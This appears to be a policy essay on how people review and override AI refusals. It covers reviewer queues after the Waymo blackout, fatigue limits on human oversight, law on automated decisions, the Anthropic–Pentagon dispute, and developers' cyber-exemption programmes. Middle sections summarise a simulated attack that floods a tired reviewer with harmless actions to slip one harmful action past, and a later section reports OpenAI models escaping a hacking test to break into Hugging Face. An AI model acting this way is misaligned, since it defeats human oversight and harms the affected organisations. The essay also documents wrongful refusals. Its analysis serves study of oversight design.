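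Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In over 96 percent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as traffic jams, so the total overstates the number caused by dark signals. The company had at first withheld the figures as trade secrets, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported.

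KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one of the city's emergency dispatchers spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's line for first responders. Dispatchers called that line 31 times in all, an official told a committee of the city's Board of Supervisors on 2 March 2026, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, states that at least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. SFCTA also refers to more than 1,500 stalled cars, but this appears to be the number of stops rather than cars.

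Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests had also slowed its answers to first responders, so the people who could have reported which cars mattered most had to wait too. A review desk needs a separate line for such calls, with staff who don't also handle routine cases.

#### Why the backlog formed

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software didn't appear to be at fault. He called the episode an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not handle so many requests for help at once. He said the company should have suspended service as soon as the cars started having problems. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake, when thousands of stopped cars might block the roads.

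By Waymo's timeline, the suspension came 55 minutes after requests rose. The hypothetical review desk above fell behind its target only 40 minutes after arrivals tripled. Waymo could reply that its cars had coped with dark signals for five hours, so the early outages didn't look like a reason to stop. The trigger for emergency measures should therefore be the number of requests arriving, which changes before waiting times do.

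KQED reported that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43 cars. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* gives about 70 as the number on duty at any given time, which would mean a larger workforce. Either staffing level could be adequate on a normal day, when few cars need help at once. Waymo's accounts omit how many requests came in that evening and how long each took to answer, so outsiders can't calculate whether more staff would have solved the problem. CBS News also attributes the stoppages to a loss of mobile coverage, which Waymo's accounts do not mention.

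More staff might not have been enough. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can make delays grow faster than a staff shortage alone would. He is speculating about Waymo from what he has observed across the industry. He also noticed that some of the stopped cars were blocking others. Such cases are not independent, because an operator may have to move one car before answering the next car's request helps.

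Smith also argues that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane may belong in a lower class of automation than one that first reaches a safe position. Failing closed is safe only if the stopped state is safe, and a car stopped in the middle of a junction is not safe.

#### What Waymo and its regulators changed

Waymo now has an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, so that it can respond earlier. It can also mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context, so they make fewer requests. Marking the blackout is probably the more valuable change, since one piece of information can resolve hundreds of similar requests. A hospital could likewise flag a network failure that causes its system to refuse every prescription because the patient's weight is missing.

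Waymo also told the March hearing that it had given the dispatchers on its emergency line more training, improved its surge staffing and created a way to prioritise operational problems. It would not say how many people it had added for surges or when its capacity would increase. KQED later reported that Supervisor Bilal Mahmood had sent a letter of inquiry about another Waymo traffic breakdown, on 4 July 2026. That breakdown may have had a different cause.

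Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wants federal rules that require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. California has acted mainly on emergency access. In April 2026, its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted rules that require companies to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds and to direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes these requirements, along with new standards for the qualifications and training of remote staff. None of the measures it describes limits how long remote staff may take to answer a query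 from a car.

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses the passenger service, asked Waymo in May for its procedures for major disruptions and approved an expansion of the service in August. San Diego's transit agency had objected to the expansion, citing the blackout. In CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), staff replied that safe driving on public roads was a matter for the DMV and that they could consider only whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met existing requirements. The approval therefore doesn't show whether Waymo's remote staffing is adequate. The DMV has barred Waymo from state freeways, but CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* attributes that decision to cars driving through construction zones.

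In its January filing, Waymo opposed any required time for answering passengers. It argued that staffing and response times change as a fleet grows and its cars learn to handle more situations alone, and proposed that companies describe their expected times instead. A fixed limit could become outdated, but an expected time does not bind the company, and it is least reliable during a surge, when people most need to know how long they will wait.

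### Priority classes, nights and handovers

At a desk with priority classes, reviewers take urgent cases first. In the example with three reviewers and 12 refusals an hour, suppose that a quarter are urgent and that reviewers finish their current case before starting another. The average wait falls from 4.4 minutes to 1.8 for urgent cases and rises to 5.3 for the others. The overall average stays the same, because changing the order doesn't add capacity.

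Priority matters much more in a surge. With four reviewers and 36 refusals an hour, urgent cases would still wait only about 4 minutes on average. The whole backlog would be ordinary cases, and after two hours a new ordinary case would wait about 96 minutes, compared with 60 without priority. That tradeoff may be worthwhile if the ordinary cases have fallbacks.

Prioritizing urgent cases stops helping if too many count as urgent, and requesters have an incentive to describe theirs that way. Urgency is better judged by the time left until harm begins, using a record such as the scheduled time of a dose. A case should also move up the queue as its deadline approaches, or a steady flow of urgent work could leave ordinary cases waiting indefinitely.

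Night cover is expensive because staffing is inefficient when few cases arrive. If only two refusals an hour arrived at night, a single reviewer would be idle two thirds of the time, yet 24 percent of cases would wait more than 5 minutes, nearly the same share as with three reviewers during the day. A second reviewer would cut that to 2 percent but would be idle most of the night. Covering one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four people working 40 hours each, not counting cover for leave and illness.

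An on-call reviewer costs less, but the time needed to wake up and log on counts against the target. If that takes 15 minutes, only about 78 percent of reviews would finish within 30 minutes, even with no queue. On-call cover therefore suits categories with longer targets or good fallbacks. Urgent categories need a reviewer who is already awake, perhaps at a desk shared with other organisations.

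Handovers between shifts also take time that a staffing plan can easily miss. If four reviewers stop at once for 15 minutes to brief their replacements, three new cases arrive meanwhile and the desk loses enough time for six reviews. An urgent case that arrives just as the handover starts loses half of its 30 minutes. Staggering the shifts avoids this because only one reviewer is away at a time. Reviewers should also write down what they have checked on each open case, or their replacements will have to start again.

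### When reviewers tire

Erlang C assumes that reviewers work at a constant speed, and it doesn't measure whether their decisions are right. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) considers what happens if reviewers become less careful as their workload grows. The paper is about people approving actions that AI coding agents propose, so it applies to refusals by analogy. A program called a guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen threshold go ahead automatically, and the rest go to a person.

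Turan tested the guard on 125 actions that he had chosen for their difficulty and labelled himself. A language model scored the actions that simple rules couldn't settle. To catch every dangerous action, the guard had to send almost every safe one to a person as well. Turan also had a language model play three reviewers and measured how far they agreed about which actions were risky. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 actions safe, while the cautious one labelled 45 safe.

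The reviewer who tires is simulated. This reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set number of reviews, called the capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by 2 percentage points with each review, until it reaches 20 percent. A dangerous action can therefore get through if the guard never sends it to the reviewer or if the reviewer is too tired to notice it.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
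|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three simulations, sending everything to the reviewer was less safe than sending about two thirds of it. Turan concludes that beyond some load, more escalation makes a system less safe. He says this follows from his assumptions about reviewer fatigue and is not a finding about real people. The simulated reviewer never takes a break or passes work to a colleague, and either would change the point at which extra escalation starts to do harm. The high failure rates also reflect a guard that performs badly on deliberately hard cases. The general claim is still plausible, but the percentages don't show where the limit lies for a real review desk.

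An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. Turan simulated this with a capacity of 25 reviews. When the guard escalated 88 percent of routine actions, adding 50 harmless ones gave the attack a 40 percent chance of success. When it escalated 26 percent, the attack always failed until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions. In both cases, the chance of success eventually rose to a ceiling of about 80 percent. Escalating fewer routine actions forces the attacker to add more harmless ones but cannot prevent the attack.

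When people review refusals, fatigue may add to automation bias and leave more harmless requests blocked. But a tired reviewer who has seen hundreds of wrongful refusals may instead start overriding refusals without reading them, which would produce wrongful releases, the counterpart of Turan's result.

A deployer can limit the loss of accuracy over a shift by capping how many cases each person reviews. At 12 refusals an hour, an eight-hour shift brings 96 cases, or 24 each for four reviewers. That is just within Turan's middle capacity of 25, if that figure is accurate. Three reviewers would have 32 cases each, and their chance of catching a harmful request would fall to 86 percent by the end of the shift. If the tripled arrivals lasted all shift, four reviewers working without a pause would decide 48 cases each, and their chance would fall to 54 percent. Real capacities will differ, and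 a deployer could estimate its own reviewers' capacity by comparing their errors early and late in a shift.

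## Deciding who may override a refusal

Reviewers can clear a queue of refused requests only if they have the authority to release them. A deployer can give that authority to the user who made the request, a licensed professional on duty, a separate duty reviewer or a review board, or it can leave the decision to the AI's developer or a regulator. The comparison of these six options rests mostly on reasoning. The evidence on review boards comes from social media, and most of the law concerns automated denials, so both apply to other AI refusals only by analogy. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was directly about who controls an AI system's refusals, but the refusals at issue were hypothetical.

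### Six possible authorities

| | Knowledge of the case | Speed | Independence from whoever gains by release | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Best | Seconds | None | Personal, if the record shows who released the action |
| Licensed professional on duty | Good | Minutes | Partial | Licence at risk; employer usually liable too |
| Separate duty reviewer | Limited to the record and a phone call | Minutes, if staffed | Good, depending on who manages them | Mostly the deployer's |
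| Review board | Good, once it has a full file | Days to months | Good, if some members are outsiders | Mostly the deployer's |
| Developer | Poor on the case, best on the system | Hours or more, without a staffed line | Mixed | Contract and product liability |
| Regulator | Poor | Weeks or more | High | Usually limited by law |

Users know the most about their own requests, but they also want the action to go ahead. Letting them override a refusal turns it into a warning, like the ones in hospital prescribing software. A warning may be enough when the user would bear most of the harm from a mistake.

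In their review, Surapani and colleagues rank the parties by authority, from the person making the request, through the deployer, to the AI agent and the tools it calls. They say authority should only shrink as one party delegates to the next. They also warn of the "confused deputy", an intermediary that carries out an action with permissions the requester lacks. A reviewer can become a confused deputy too. If a bank's reviewer may release any payment, a clerk with a £10,000 limit could get a £1 million payment through by appealing the system's refusal. The reviewer should therefore check the clerk's own limit as well as the reason for the refusal.

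A licensed professional, such as a pharmacist or a control-room engineer, can often look at the patient or the equipment and decide within minutes whether to override a refusal. Some already hold emergency powers, as reactor operators in the United States do. It is harder to ensure that the professional is independent of the person who made the request. On a small ward at night, the doctor on duty may have made the request, and a pharmacist who blocks a colleague's order has to work with that colleague the next day.

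A separate duty reviewer has no stake in the request unless their reporting line gives them one. If the reviewer answers to a head of payments whose bonus depends on payments going out, the reviewer is not much more independent than the clerk.

The developer knows why its filter blocked the request and may have seen the same request in attacks on other customers, but it knows little about the patient or the substation. Its interests also conflict, because it earns money from customers who get answers and loses its reputation if its system helps someone cause a disaster. Developers can approve some users in advance through access programmes, which is more practical than ruling on single requests during an emergency. A regulator is even further from the individual case, and is better placed to decide who must be able to override refusals than to decide urgently whether one patient should get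 a drug.

Liability affects how reviewers use their authority. They may put their own losses into the earlier formula for when to override. Suppose a reviewer could lose her job over a wrongful release but would lose nothing over a wrongful refusal. By that formula, she should never override. The deployer can correct this by accepting liability for overrides that follow its rules and by examining upheld refusals as closely as overrides.

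Developers may face a similar pressure. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a revised product liability directive. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) says that when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the directive lets courts presume a defect unless the producer disproves it. A developer that expects more claims over harmful answers than over refusals has a reason to make its filters stricter.

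### Two-person approval

Under two-person approval, a refused action goes ahead only if two people agree to release it. This makes wrongful releases rarer and wrongful refusals more common. If each reviewer releases 10 percent of harmful requests and blocks 10 percent of harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent, together they release only 1 percent of the harmful requests but block 19 percent of the harmless ones.

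Whether that is worthwhile depends mainly on H, the harm of a wrongful release. The table uses the earlier worked case and assumes the two reviewers work at the same time, so the second adds staff cost but no delay.

| Harm of a wrongful release | Refuse | One reviewer | Two reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 38 | 14.55 | 14.47 |
| 10,000 | 38 | 59.55 | 18.97 |
| 100,000 | 38 | 509.55 | 63.97 |

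In the first row, the second reviewer makes almost no difference. In the second, a single reviewer does more harm than refusing everybody, while two reviewers halve the loss from refusing. Requiring two approvals can therefore allow review in some categories that would otherwise have to be locked. In the last row, even two reviewers make too many mistakes, so the category should stay locked.

These gains depend on the second reviewer judging independently. If the second reviewer copies the first in half of all cases, the cost in the middle row rises from 18.97 to about 39.8, slightly worse than refusing everything. To prevent copying, each reviewer should record a decision before seeing the other's, and the two should preferably come from different teams. A deployer could save time by sending the second reviewer only the cases that the first wants to release, but the second reviewer would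 then know the first one's decision.

Two-person approval also takes more staff time. If every case at the desk described earlier needed two reviewers, the work would occupy four people full time. The rule suits a few dangerous categories, such as energising a line or releasing a very large payment, and the night shift needs a second qualified person to approve these cases.

### Duty reviewers and review boards

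Most deployers need someone who can decide quickly and a group that can think carefully, and one body can rarely do both. Usually, a duty reviewer decides urgent cases alone, under written rules. The review board writes those rules, chooses the locked categories and decides hard cases that can wait. It also examines a sample of the duty reviewer's past decisions and changes the rules where they produced bad results.

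If a duty reviewer can't decide an urgent case, the timeout rule should settle it, because the board won't meet in time. The board should judge duty reviewers on what they could have known at the time. If it punishes them for reasonable overrides that turned out badly, they will learn to uphold every refusal.

The Oversight Board, which rules on Meta's decisions to remove posts or leave them up, shows how fast a formal board can work. It allows up to 90 days for a standard case and 30 for an expedited one, though it has said an expedited decision could take as little as 48 hours. Its members are independent of Meta, which funds the board through a trust.

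The board first used its expedited procedure in December 2023, for two videos from the war between Israel and Hamas. One showed the aftermath of a strike near al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. Meta's software had removed that video and then rejected the user's appeal without human review. The board published its decisions 12 days after announcing the cases, and by then Meta had restored both videos.

The decisions were still useful because the board also examined why the software had made the mistake. After the 7 October attack, Meta had lowered the confidence its software needed before removing a post, and the board found that this made mistaken removals more likely. Someone reviewing one post at a time might never have noticed the change.

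Meta must carry out the Oversight Board's ruling on an individual post unless that would break the law, but it may reject the board's wider recommendations. In 2023 users sent the board roughly 400,000 appeals, and it issued about 50 decisions. The hypothetical desk with 12 refusals an hour would receive 50 cases in little more than four hours. A hospital's board could meet much sooner than the Oversight Board, since it need not consult the public or publish its reasons worldwide, but even a one-hour meeting is too slow when a patient needs a drug within the hour.

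### What the law requires of the person who decides

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include software for assessing creditworthiness. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, guard against automation bias, disregard or override their output, and stop them. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

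These powers fit automated denials well, because a person who overrides a loan rejection can grant the loan. They fit a model's own refusals less well, because a doctor who disregards a model's refusal to advise on a dose still has no advice. Most general-purpose assistants are not high-risk systems in any case.

Article 14 also contains a two-person rule. If a system identifies someone remotely from a face or another physical trait, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum where the rule would be disproportionate. The rule is only an analogy for overriding refusals, because the two people are approving an action the AI proposed. But it shows that legislators considered one reviewer too few to guard against a false match.

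The high-risk duties are not yet in force. Bauer explains that an amending law postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, also doubts that inspectors can verify the power to override, because they can see that a deployer assigned and trained someone but not whether that person could detect a bad output and reverse it. Draft guidelines from the European Commission address part of this problem. Under them, adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk category if that person can't actually overturn the output.

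Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. Where a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person affected can still demand human intervention, put their case and contest the decision.

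SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score for a woman whose loan application a bank then rejected. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An employee's signature therefore doesn't take a score outside Article 22 of the GDPR if the score effectively settles the matter. By analogy, a reviewer who upholds every refusal the software makes isn't really making a decision.

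The United Kingdom loosened its version of this rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Companies may now make more kinds of decision automatically, but people affected by significant ones can still make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it.

Rules in the United States vary by state. From January 2027, California's privacy regulations give consumers the right to opt out of automated technology that makes significant decisions about matters such as loans, housing and healthcare. In many cases, a business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets consumers appeal to a person with the authority to overturn the decision. In 2024, Colorado passed a right to appeal to a human, but legislators postponed it before it took effect.

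All these rights belong to the patient, customer or applicant. They don't entitle an engineer to a review when a developer's filter blocks her work. Whether she gets one depends on her employer's contract with the developer. The largest public dispute about AI refusals in 2026 was over such a contract.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense in July 2025. The company barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. It enforced these limits through the contract and safeguards built into the models, according to Nolan (2026) in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’*. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for "any lawful purpose".

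#### The missile question

*Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a conversation in early December 2025 between Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Michael asked whether Anthropic would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were flying towards the United States and Claude could stop them. People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. People familiar with Anthropic's view said the company had offered an exception for missile defence.

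The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* describes an attack with a single intercontinental missile and dates the meeting to January. A defence official characterised Amodei's reply as "You could call us and we'd work it out." Anthropic called the officials' account "patently false" and said that every version of its proposed contract would have allowed missile defence. No recording or transcript has established what Amodei said.

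In the officials' version, the system stays blocked until the developer answers the telephone, which is too slow when a missile may arrive within half an hour. In Anthropic's version, the military would have standing permission to use the system for missile defence and would not need to call. However, a Pentagon official told Albergotti that "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," and standing permissions cover only the emergencies that somebody foresaw.

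The Pentagon's own proposal also had a weakness. If lawfulness is the only limit and the military judges what is lawful during an operation, then the military, as the user, decides whether to override a refusal of its own request. Courts and Congress might intervene later, but they can't undo a strike or a search of private data.

#### Reliability and redundancy

Michael also worried about a refusal during an operation. After US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, Anthropic asked its partner Palantir whether Claude had been used. Anthropic described the inquiry as routine, but Michael took it as a sign that the military could lose access, and asked what would happen if "some refusal happened for the next fight like this one". Ma (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* that he told this story on a podcast. Until shortly before then,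 Claude had been the only AI model authorised for classified work.

Michael responded by bringing in other suppliers, because he needed "redundancy". He also wanted every supplier to accept identical terms. Having several suppliers would protect the military against a breakdown at one company, but the identical terms would leave no supplier with a contractual right to object.

In Anthropic's argument about weapons, Amodei wrote that the most advanced AI systems were "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and could not match the judgement of trained troops. If he is right, a wrongful release could kill soldiers or civilians. Michael worried about wrongful refusals, which could also lead to deaths. Neither side published an estimate of how often these errors would occur.

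The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, sees merit in both positions. It argues that refusals built into a model can't adequately account for context, and that the Pentagon had a legitimate concern that a refusal might stop necessary work. It also argues that loose terms of use encourage automation bias, because people who are allowed to use the system for anything gradually stop exercising their own judgement. It proposes clearer law and enforceable oversight, so that the outcome doesn't depend on one company's willingness to refuse.

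#### The outcome so far

Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms on 26 February 2026. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. On 3 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk. The department then ordered Claude removed within 180 days and barred contractors from using it in their work for the department.

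Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In August, a federal court in California set aside the designation under the first law, which requires a threat of sabotage or subversion by an adversary. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the second law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks was such manipulation, whatever the company's motive.

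The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that this reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces restrictions it dislikes, even if those restrictions are lawful and applied in good faith. National Law Review adds that the reading could also cover ordinary commercial features, such as a software company's ability to cut off a customer who hasn't paid.

The US federal court ruling on Anthropic confirms that the Pentagon may exclude a supplier that keeps the power to refuse, but it does not give the Pentagon a way to override Claude's refusals. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the exclusion applies to the department's own systems and its contractors' work for it, not to the whole government. A hospital or bank has a similar but weaker remedy, since it can change suppliers but can't make others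 do the same.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

#### Refusals in government contracts

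The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, tried to settle the same question by contract. Under its draft clause of March 2026, an AI system "must not refuse" to produce outputs or analyses because of a vendor's "discretionary policies", as quoted in Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause*. The clause also gave the government a licence for any lawful purpose. Vendors would not have had to retrain their models to comply, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. A model could therefore have kept refusing requests it had been trained to refuse, even after the vendor removed its filters and changed its terms.

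GSA dropped the ban on refusals from its second draft in June, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). The final clause took effect on 19 October. It overrides conflicting vendor policies, but *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) mentions no ban on refusals. Contractors must tell the government within seven days about changes that materially weaken a model's safety guardrails. The government may suspend use of a model at any time, so an agency that objects to a vendor's refusals can stop using the model even if it can't override them.

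## How AI developers review blocked security work

AI developers deliberately block some computer security work, and they publish procedures for security staff to get an exemption. These procedures are direct evidence of how companies review their own systems' refusals, and two attacks in 2026 tested them. The published procedures don't include overturn rates, so there is still little evidence about how well the developers' reviewers decide.

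### The refusals at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's internal systems. The security team had a log of more than 17,000 events and needed to work out what the intruder had done and which credentials it had reached. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first sent the material to hosted models, which developers run on their own machines and sell access to over the internet. Analysing an attack this way requires submitting the attacker's real commands, and the developers' filters blocked the requests because they could not tell the team from an attacker.

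The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (anyone can download and run it) from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hugging Face estimates that this let it do in hours what would usually take days. The estimate compares working with AI to working without it, not GLM-5.2 to the models that had blocked its requests. It still gives a rough idea of how much time a team with no fallback would have lost to the refusals. Hugging Face did not report how long it spent on blocked requests before switching, so the actual delay is unknown.

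Running the model on its own machines also kept the attacker's data, and any credentials in it, inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and vet such a model before an incident, but added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". But its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that a team in the middle of an attack can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code or get its account flagged. Delangue has a commercial interest in this argument because his business depends on open models.

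The intruder turned out to be a group of OpenAI models that had escaped from a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its access programme for defenders after Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion. Hugging Face has not named the developers whose filters blocked its requests.

Rob T. Lee, who helped write a post-mortem of the attack, wrote for SANS, a security training institute: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." His advice is right for an attack that, by his account, lasted about four days. Hugging Face had good reason to switch models, but switching also bypasses review. A deployer that plans to do the same should decide beforehand who may order a switch and for what kind of work.

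### Why developers block the work

OpenAI explained its blocks early in 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* argues that the knowledge behind malware analysis and penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) can also be used to cause harm. The company diverted traffic that looked risky to a less capable model. It planned to replace most checks on whole accounts with checks on individual requests, although its current rules still allow it to limit accounts.

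Anthropic likewise sent security requests blocked by Fable 5's cautious filters to an older model. The company's Dianne Penn acknowledged in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* that the blocked requests might include some legitimate work.

The American government also gave both companies reason to be cautious. Forlini reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to block the distribution of two Anthropic models after hearing of a way around Fable 5's cyber filters. It also initially asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could offer assurances about its filters.

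David Sacks, formerly the administration's adviser on AI, took the opposite view after the Hugging Face attack, seeing no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue. His argument is strong where a downloadable model is as good as the hosted one, because the filter then delays honest users and barely hinders attackers, but it is weaker where the hosted model is much more capable. Forlini cites reporting that GLM-5.2 was on a par with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the gap may have been small for the log analysis. It could be larger for finding new weaknesses with the most capable hosted models.

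Anthropic has also tried to avoid judging users at all. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes direct access to a model as the riskiest arrangement, because a malicious user can steer it. The company therefore offers some capabilities through tools that return only a fixed kind of output, such as a suggested patch. This works well for scanning code, but a team reconstructing an intrusion may need to ask questions that the tool's designers did not foresee.

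### Complaints about wrongful refusals

Anthropic introduced stricter cyber filters with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. That month, users of its programming tool, Claude Code, filed more than 30 reports that the filters had blocked apparently harmless material, according to SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*. The blocked material included prompts in Russian, exercises for a security course and work in structural biology. In some cases the filters blocked users despite an exemption that Anthropic had already approved.

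The security researcher Graham Helton ran into one of these blocks when he asked Claude Code to look for patterns in the configuration options of Git, a common tool for tracking changes to code. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) reproduces the notice that his request appeared to violate the usage policy.

OpenAI's users have complained about the appeals as well as the blocks. In a forum discussion that sergeykomlev began with *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, one participant reported hearing only that the decision remained in effect. This is a single anecdote, and the other complaints don't reliably show how common the problem is either. Thirty reports could come from a widespread fault or from a few unlucky users among a great many, and people who switch to another model without complaining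 aren't counted. The complaints establish that wrongful refusals happen and that approval doesn't always prevent them.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's main remedy is to verify security staff in advance and relax the filters for them. The company divided the programme into three tiers in October 2026. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). A red team imitates attackers to test an organisation's defences.

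| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported weaknesses | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests and development of attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but running late |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attack tests on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

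Most hospitals, banks and utilities would belong in the first tier. Anthropic says operating critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organisation for Specialized Access. It reviews every application for that tier in depth with the US government, and applicants must show what they cannot do with Red Team Access.

Some requests stay prohibited in every tier. They include mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system with traffic), physical damage, extortion, election interference and anything with a stated malicious purpose. These are the locked refusals described earlier. The rest of the programme determines who is exempt from the reviewable ones.

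Applicants have to prove who they are, describe their security work and confirm that they have certain protections, such as multi-factor login. In an earlier version of the rules, Anthropic also lists the risks that a government could compel access and that an organisation might pass capabilities on. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

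Anthropic retains members' data to watch for misuse, unless an organisation has an exemption. By default, the programme also requires human review of automated safety flags. People therefore examine individual requests, but mainly to catch abuse by approved users rather than to release work that a filter has wrongly blocked. If an approved user is still blocked, Anthropic suggests checking that an administrator has assigned the access and that the work falls within the tier. It also warns that some permitted work will still be blocked.

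A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. Someone who applies for a higher tier but qualifies for a lower one gets the lower tier while the review continues, so in an emergency a red team could at least start on incident response.

Earlier in October, Anthropic aimed to answer every application within seven business days. The newer two-day target is a clear improvement for defenders, but they still have to wait after approval. On most products, an administrator must then assign the access to particular people or projects. Customers who use Anthropic's Mythos models through a cloud provider wait about five more business days.

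Two of the programme's rules could cut off or delay a deployer's access during an attack. If a Red Team or Specialized member goes over its user limit in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces there lose access until it is back within the limit. Adding one extra colleague could therefore lock out the whole team. A security firm also needs separate approval, which takes about a week, before it uses its access for customers. A hospital that relies on an outside firm should ask whether the firm has that approval.

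### OpenAI's limits, appeals and access programme

OpenAI reviews suspicious activity as well as applicants. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, automated systems look for signs of misuse and can temporarily cut off access to a model when activity passes a threshold. If a deployer labels each user's requests with a unique identifier, OpenAI may suspend only that user, after human review and warnings. Without those labels, it may suspend the entire organisation. A hospital analyst who uploads an attack log could then cut off every other hospital tool that depends on the same model.

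A customer who thinks the limit is a mistake and needs access back before a seven-day period ends can appeal to OpenAI's support staff, but the company doesn't promise an answer within any particular time. The whole attack on Hugging Face lasted less than seven days, so someone responding to an attack like that would depend on the appeal.

Support staff also handle complaints about individual blocks. OpenAI asks for the exact message, the model, the time of the request and a short description of the task with sensitive details removed. This is sensible, but the reviewer may then have less information than the filter had. A description such as "analysing a log from our own server" gives the reviewer little to check unless OpenAI can retrieve the original request or confirm who owns the server.

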